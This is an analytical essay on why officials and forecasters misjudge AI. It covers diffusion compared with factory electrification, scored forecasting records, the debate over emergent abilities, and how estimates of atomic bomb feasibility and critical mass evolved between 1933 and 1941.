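Independent evidence from 2026 also suggests that companies get much less from AI than they could, but the quality of this evidence varies. The research firm Gartner found that only 3% of organisations say they have met their goals for productivity and savings from AI (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*), but a company that hoped to save 30% and saved 20% would count among the other 97%. *AI adoption rises, but ROI still lags* (Malinga, 2026) reports an estimate that 87% of workers use AI at a beginner's level. The analyst based this on observation and interviews with practitioners, so it is little more than an informed impression.

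The most informative account, *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), describes gains that individuals report but their employers cannot find. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought. A workplace consultant told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to write. If a team spends two days a week programming and three days deciding, it would save only two days in five even if AI wrote the code instantly.

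Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Peck cites this as a sign that AI has not yet paid off. But margins could stay flat even if AI saved companies some money, since competing firms may pass the savings on to customers.

People also misjudge their own gains from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is out of date. The misperception is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they saved, including one of 9,000 workers that OpenAI uses to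 link advanced features with higher productivity.

### The electric motor

Economists expect general-purpose technologies, those with uses across most of the economy, to raise productivity slowly at first. David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, made the standard case for this using the history of factory electrification. He was trying to explain the economist Robert Solow's observation that computers were in wide use by the late 1980s but their effect did not appear in the productivity statistics.

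In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners had to place machines near the engine, regardless of the order the work required. At first they just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. Productivity barely improved, because the rest of the factory stayed the same, according to the History News Network's account of David's argument.

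*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes the two later stages. In the first, owners divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. In the second, they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then spread production over a single floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. Workers could start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts.

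Factories took decades to switch to electric motors. By David's figures, the motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and half around 1920. Electric drive saved some energy, but Devine (1983) argues in *From Shafts to Wires* that its larger benefit was letting factories produce more with the same labour and capital. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than before. Labour markets and management also changed in that decade, so electricity explains only part of the acceleration.

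An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason not to replace them until they wore out. Reorganising also lowers output before it raises it. If a firm with a hundred workers assigns ten of them to redesign its processes, it will produce roughly a tenth less until the redesign starts to raise output. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. Low productivity figures are therefore consistent both with a technology that does little and with one whose users are still reorganising around it.

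In more recent research, however, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) found that productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived, and that reorganisation followed quickly too. Their paper, *Powering Up Productivity*, compared American industries and counties between 1890 and 1940, using the fact that energy-intensive industries near early hydroelectric plants had the most to gain from electricity. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* used records of individual factories in North Carolina and found that those that electrified pulled ahead of those that did not. The national payoff may have been slow mainly because electricity was not yet worth the cost for most factories. If so, a few firms today could already be gaining a great deal from AI even though averages across large companies are flat.

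AI also lacks some of the physical obstacles to adoption. Nobody has to rebuild an office to use a chatbot, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Those who expect slow diffusion reply that the economic effects depend on how deeply organisations build the technology into their work, rather than on how many people sign up. The speed of adoption differs by field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years, while experts expect driverless vehicles to still be limited in 2030. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to adopt AI.

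### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, draw on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products from them, deciding to adopt those products, and diffusion. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains diffusion as the changes in organisations, laws and habits that make adoption worthwhile. Faster progress in the laboratory directly speeds up only the invention of new methods.

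In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Employers, courts, regulators and insurers can therefore shape a new model's effects after it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can predict the harms, so they want institutions to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harms and recover from them.

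In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly and call for serious institutional reform. In medicine, they say, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They treat that bottleneck as a starting point and ask whether testing could safely become faster.

A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that diffusion is slow, especially where safety matters, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's impact. Others doubt that diffusion will be slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out their argument that a sufficiently capable system could learn on the job, adapt to an organisation and solve the problems of its own deployment. An electric motor, by contrast, could not redesign the factory around it. But even such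 an AI system could not grant itself a licence or accept legal liability, and the failures of current agents in real work suggest that most deployments still need considerable human effort.

The argument that AI spreads slowly is weakest for deliberate misuse. A criminal needs only a working method and a target, whereas a hospital needs approval, trained staff and new procedures before it can benefit from AI. The Chinese state-sponsored group that built a spying scaffold around Claude Code did not have to wait for ordinary companies to learn to use the tool. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in January 2026. If one in a thousand could use it to its limit, that would be more than 800,000 people, and nothing could be learned about them from the median user's habits.

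Such users can come from anywhere, and what they learn spreads. *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter, quotes a Wall Street Journal column about people, including an Australian goatherd, who found a way to have Claude Code produce finished programs without human help.

Institutions can have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Peck reports that banks are delaying major changes because they fear hacks and liability for what an AI agent might do with a customer's money. That caution prevents some accidents, but it may also delay the use of AI to defend against attacks. Slow diffusion therefore gives institutions more time to manage changes in jobs and services than to prepare for attacks.

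### How the gap affects policy

An official who judges AI by ordinary use will tend to underestimate it. The official may know only a basic chatbot, see colleagues use it to tidy up emails, and read that productivity has hardly changed. Each observation can be accurate but is weak evidence of what a skilled user could do with the best model. Mollick warned in 2024 that people who underrate existing systems will also be less prepared for future ones.

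The fact that a model has an ability does not mean that everyone will soon use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policies designed for rapid deployment may be premature, while those that assume slow adoption may be too weak to manage the risks. Officials can reduce both errors by separately estimating typical use, for questions about employment and public services, and the most capable use, for questions about security.

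The idea of a gap has also made adoption a matter of national competition. Osborne warned in January 2026 that a few countries would pull further ahead and that others might fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. His employer, OpenAI, offered governments help with schools, health services, disaster planning and cybersecurity. It already had partnerships with eleven countries, and in Estonia it had put ChatGPT into every secondary school. Governments may benefit from such programmes, but tokens per user would be a poor way to rank countries, because a country could raise its figure without producing more.

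Even sceptics of rapid change favour adoption. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference advise policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion, though they also list hasty adoption as a danger. This advice is in tension with the argument that slow diffusion gives governments more time, because speeding up adoption leaves them less. The tension is smaller if defenders adopt first. A power company becomes harder to attack if it uses AI to find flaws in its own software, but easier to attack if it lets an untested agent control its equipment. Wide adoption also brings the entrenchment that Collingridge described, because a government whose schools and cyber defences depend on one company's model will find it hard to restrict that model later.

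## How wrong have early estimates been, and in which direction?

Like officials, most professional forecasters have underestimated AI in recent years when they had to put numbers and dates on what models would be able to do. But some well-known predicted dates, such as those for driverless cars, were years too early.

### Forecasts with scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either experts in the relevant fields or superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

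| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But a model that improves at mathematics usually improves at reading too, so a single misjudgement about the pace of progress could explain every underestimate in the table.

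The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore cannot explain their low forecasts for AI. Across all questions, individual participants were also no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend.

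In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, scored forecasts of the next eighteen months by superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads, the public and himself. Several of the forecasts came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The time-horizon figures below are from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

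| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
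| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time | Panel experts | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on the harder part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

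He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread percentages. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so forecasts that assume equal steps in percentage points will be too low.

Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or national output. The underestimates in his article are mainly about test scores and sales.

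Forecasters who already expected rapid progress predicted AI test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a programming test, forecasting 88% when the result was 81%, and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%.

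The forecasters' errors about the wider world matter more for governance. They expected three leading companies to earn $16 billion a year, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. An official who relied on these forecasts would have prepared for less danger and more public pressure than there was.

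The boldest forecasters overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

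Forecasters learn from such results. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran forecasting contests in which researchers badly underestimated language models in 2021 but were much more accurate a year later, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By spring 2026 the superforecasters had become more optimistic than the experts. Their median date for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

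Both dates still look late. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May, and reaching eight hours requires fewer than one and a half doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results suggest for task length, that would take about five months. Either the forecasters expected a sharp slowdown or they again did not extend the trend.

### Forecasts that were too early

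Car companies made some of the best-known overestimates. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021, and Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Neither happened, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so the predictions were wrong mainly about timing and scale.

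AI researchers had made similar mistakes much earlier. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. For decades, forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that researchers' median forecast for it moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in one from 2023. The new date was 24 years away, which is within that range, so the change might reflect real evidence or just the same tendency.

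Disappointment can produce the opposite error. The Science Research Council, which funded much of British science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. His 1973 report found that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised. He saw value in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain, but very little in trying to connect the two by building general-purpose robots.

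Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each of twenty steps faces 10^20 sequences, so a method that solves a toy problem may be impractical on a real one. This was a fair criticism of the programs of 1973, but it predicted poorly what later methods could do, because programs that learn which options are promising do not have to try them all.

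After the report, public funding for AI fell sharply, and research continued at only a few British universities. The government did not resume large-scale support until 1983, when it feared Japan was pulling ahead in computing. The cuts also left fewer people in Britain who could have demonstrated that Lighthill was too pessimistic.

### Why averages are easier to predict than single abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasts the smooth change in a model's average error with its surprising abilities, and compares the problem to predicting the weather. A season's average temperature is easier to predict than one day's because individual days vary more. Similarly, a model's overall error is an average over an enormous range of text, and one skill affects so little of that text that it can change quickly without visibly moving the average.

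*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-weight version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-weight version got 80%. Someone who tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the largest one to add.

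Developers can sometimes forecast how well a model will do on a group of tasks. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems from this group, even though the average improved smoothly.

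### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It collects dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. The threshold varied between models. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, but Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much.

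A model's failure at a task can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model with broadly the same design, and it could do the task.

Whether an elicitation technique works can also depend on the model's size. Asking a model to reason step by step helped only models trained with more than roughly 10^23 FLOP, so a developer who tried it on a small model would have concluded that it was useless.

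Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper, argued that the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the average error per token falls smoothly as a model grows, following (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

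If a model gets each token right with probability p, and all L tokens in an answer must be right, the chance of a correct answer is about p^L. This chance stays near zero while p is moderate and then climbs steeply, even if p rises gradually.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate the length of task a model can complete with probability s. If each step succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

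| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Both sides can accept every number in this table. When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, success on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues would measure accuracy on each step, see gradual improvement and calculate the success rate for the whole task. A tester who marks only finished answers would see models go from usually failing the task to usually completing it. On a hundred-step task, the same tester would see no successes at first, and then success in more than a third of attempts.

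The table can also explain some overestimates. Suppose a driverless car needs no help on 99.9% of miles. It will complete a 20-mile demonstration without help 98% of the time, but it will almost never drive 10,000 miles, a year's distance, without help. Someone who judges the car by the demonstration will therefore expect too much of it. Grading an AI model only on whether it finishes hundred-step tasks can lead to the opposite error, expecting too little of the next model.

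Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used many more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance, so some scores of zero had come from tests too short to detect a rare success. In a large collection of benchmarks, two scoring rules without partial credit accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps in image models just by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

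Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that scoring only exact answers might make gradual improvement look like emergence, and they found that models' underlying error fell before their scores improved. But this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise.

The US House Science Committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" emergence. That claim is too strong because, as CSET points out, researchers devised the smoother measures after they had seen the jumps. Such measures can provide a warning only if researchers devise them in advance. For planning a biological attack, for example, there is no agreed list of steps for which a model could get partial credit.

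### What later studies found

Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two broad knowledge tests to evaluate models at successive points in their training. Performance improved only after the training error fell below a threshold, whether the researchers counted correct answers or used the probability the model gave to them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other exceptions, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also argues that the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps could miss a rise from 20% to 90%.

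Chance may also matter. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add, changing only the random numbers used at the start of training. The results fell into two clusters rather than spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure. A developer who trains one large model cannot be sure beforehand which cluster it will fall into.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to forecast. On others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Changing details of an experiment, such as the number of answer choices, could make a predictable task unpredictable. The models were fairly small, so the 39% may not hold for frontier models.

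Forecasts work better when a developer keeps the data and training method fixed. Performance on tasks then often follows a simple curve, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). But developers keep changing their methods, especially for the later stages of training, and models with similar amounts of initial training compute now differ widely in performance.

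The assumption of constant accuracy per step also fails in practice. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but the best of those that answered without reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted errors into a model's earlier answers, it made more errors afterwards, apparently because it continued the pattern. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and one version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. A forecaster who extended the results of the older models would have missed that improvement.

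Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that scoring produces many of the jumps, but it does not produce all of them.

### Promises as a way of raising money

Public forecasts are not always attempts to be accurate. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente showed in the 1990s how a promise about a technology can become an obligation. Engineers say what a technology could do, and funders set aside money for it. The engineers then have to deliver, and competitors join in because they fear being left behind.

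Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) brought together research of this kind in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They argue that expectations help create a technology by attracting money and allies and by coordinating the work of people who have never met. This rewards exaggeration, since researchers who make modest promises may lose the competition for funding. If the results disappoint, the field may lose both credibility and funding, as British AI did after the Lighthill report.

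Todd found that AI company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, even though their need for enormous investments gives them a reason to promise a lot. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. The leaders may have had better information, because they see unreleased models. They could also help make their forecasts come true, since confident forecasts bring in money for computing, which improves the next model. Todd's scores cannot separate the two explanations. A forecast that depends on investment may fail if investors lose confidence, even if the technical reasoning was sound.

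### Does AI have a certainty trough?

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He found that people's doubts about the missiles' accuracy varied with their distance from the work. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. Managers and officers who relied on the figures were much more confident. Outsiders, including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, had the greatest doubts. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt among the managers and officers the "certainty trough".

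AI fits this pattern only in part. The heads of AI companies are committed to the technology but mostly do not train the models themselves, so they resemble MacKenzie's managers, and they were more confident than AI researchers in general. But many ordinary users lack this confidence and so fall outside the trough. The beginners Mollick described doubt the model because they have used it badly, whereas a missile officer had no easy way to try the missile.

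Builders may also be too close to their work to judge it. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied climate modellers, reported in 2005 that some of them were less alert to their models' weaknesses than scientists in neighbouring fields. The makers of a language model also lack a full list of its abilities, which makes it harder for them to judge.

The trough describes only how confident people are, and doubtful experts can still be wrong. AI researchers were doubtful about mathematics, and their median date of about 2054 was nearly three decades too late. When experts express doubt, an official should ask whether they doubt that a system works now or that it will improve, because knowing its present faults helps much more in judging the first than the second.

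### The direction of error, and the cases people remember

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and revenue. The prominent overestimates concern whole jobs and machines in public places. A plausible reason is that tests consist of separate tasks with clear answers, and developers can train for such tasks. Doing a job or driving a car requires going a long time without a serious mistake, and often a regulator's permission.

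This record doesn't support applying a fixed correction to new estimates. A forecaster who averages an old trend with a new one will guess too low while progress accelerates and too high when it slows down. Simon and Newell were far too optimistic about AI in 1958, but adding a few years to every AI forecast to correct for their mistake would have made most recent forecasts worse.

Even the scored forecasts give an incomplete picture, because tournaments need questions with clear answers. This favours questions about benchmarks and published revenue over questions about, for example, how much money a hospital saves. A tournament about savings in ordinary workplaces might find more overestimates.

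Remembered cases are a much worse guide. Loud predictions are usually bold, so a list of them will contain many exaggerations. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records "the loudest public predictions about AI", and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The failures include forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The successful forecast was of a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

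Collections of mistaken scepticism have the opposite bias. People remember the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power because others later proved him wrong, but hardly anyone remembers the sceptics who were right about inventions that failed. To learn how often people err in each direction, researchers need a list of questions written before the answers were known. The 2022 tournament provides one, but its results so far cover only four AI outcomes, and the next batch of answers is due in 2030.

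## What did the atomic bomb show about underestimating a technology?

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power was one of a series of estimates that shaped the history of the atomic bomb. Between 1933 and 1949, scientists and officials misjudged whether a bomb was possible, how much uranium it needed, what it would cost and how close other countries were to having one. Some estimates were too low and others too high. The most influential estimate pointed governments in the right direction even though it was wrong by a factor of nearly eighty.

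### From "moonshine" to fission

In 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who said physicists could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote the remark with that qualification, which shorter versions leave out. Rutherford had good evidence. The year before, two of his colleagues at Cambridge had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons, and each split released a lot of energy. But so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Decades of exaggeration had also irritated Rutherford, with enthusiasts imagining bicycle lamps lit by radium and a car that could drive around the earth on an ounce of it.

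The remark was fair about existing methods but a poor guide to methods nobody had thought of yet. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thought of one within days. Neutrons, discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

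The historian Weart points out in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, and that the reactions he was considering could not have worked. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report*, she could not tell whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to alert the military, but it did neither.

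Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. That year Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and concluded that they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. For four years fission had resembled a latent ability in an AI model, because laboratories could produce it but did not know that they could.

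### The attempt at secrecy

Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was easy to think of. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who had thought of it in the six years before that. After news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of it within about a week.

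Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Ord sees the same misunderstanding in discussions of AI, where researchers think it conservative to assume that progress will be no faster than expected, and safety specialists think it conservative to assume that it will be faster.

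By March 1939, Fermi and Szilard's group and Joliot's group had each found that fission releases neutrons. The Americans agreed to delay their papers, but the French had received only a tentative letter from Szilard, and they published. A friend of Szilard's then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, but Joliot rejected it on April 7. That day his team submitted a second paper, reporting that each fission released three or four neutrons.

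Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such an agreement. If others published first, he might also lose the funding he needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American news report had led his team to believe that the main result was already public. Publication also seemed nearly harmless to them because they underestimated the danger. They imagined a bomb as a mass of several tonnes of natural uranium, so they thought it was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

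The second French paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both governments began official research. The paper's estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission was too high; the true number is about 2.5. The Americans had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

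A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In June 1940, as France was falling, the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones. The government was not involved. Szilard had already persuaded a colleague to delay a paper that suggested a route to plutonium, the other material for a bomb, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons.

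The carbon result mattered because a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists measured carbon incorrectly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord's account gives a reason to doubt this, because Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of carbon in a prominent American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently never noticed.

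### How much uranium?

Fission releases neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, but they escape only through its surface. A larger sphere has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those that escape.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Material | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
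| May 1939 | Francis Perrin, Paris | Natural uranium | 44 tonnes, or 13 with a reflector around it |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Birmingham | Uranium-235 | 0.6 kg |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, Britain | Uranium-235 | About 10 kg for a bomb |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, United States | Uranium-235 | 2 to 100 kg |
| Spring 1942 | Anonymous report to the German army | Uranium-235 | 10 to 100 kg |
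| Modern value | | Uranium-235, bare sphere | 46 kg |

The estimate fell from tonnes to kilograms mainly because the material changed from natural uranium to uranium-235. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Ord says Perrin's figure was for uranium-235, but Weart explains that physicists in 1939 were still thinking of natural uranium. By 1940 they knew that no block of natural uranium, however large, could sustain a chain reaction.

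Frisch and Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, asked what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, first estimated the mean free path λ, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. If there are n nuclei in each cubic centimetre and each presents a target of area σ, called its cross-section, then

λ = 1/(nσ).

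They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, so n was about 3.8 × 10^22. They took σ to be 10^−23 square centimetres, which made λ 2.6 centimetres. They calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times λ, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested about a kilogram for a bomb.

Their main mistake was the cross-section. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the best modern value as about 1.2 × 10^−24, roughly an eighth of theirs. The critical radius is proportional to 1/σ and the mass to the cube of the radius, so their estimate of the mass was too small by a factor of about 8.3³, or 580. Correcting this alone would have raised the estimate to nearly 350 kg.

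The true value is much lower than that because other mistakes had the opposite effect. Frisch and Peierls assumed too low a density and ignored scattering, in which nuclei deflect neutrons, delaying their escape. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) finds that the scattering was already known and that their cross-section was twenty times the known value. Frisch and Peierls seem to have overlooked a measurement published in 1939, although they knew the article that reported it.

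Even so, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis "fundamentally sound". Their important insight was to use fast neutrons. In a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, the reaction would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow appreciably. By then the heat would have burst the bomb and scattered the uranium, so the explosion would be little stronger than an ordinary one. In nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would multiply about 25,000 times faster and release much of the energy before the bomb flew apart.

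The mistaken figure also led to the right conclusion on what mattered most to a government, whether an aircraft could carry such a bomb. An aircraft could carry either 600 grams or 46 kg of uranium, but not 44 tonnes. The error mattered more for production. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kg about fifteen months, which was slow but might still be in time for the war.

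### How the estimate became policy

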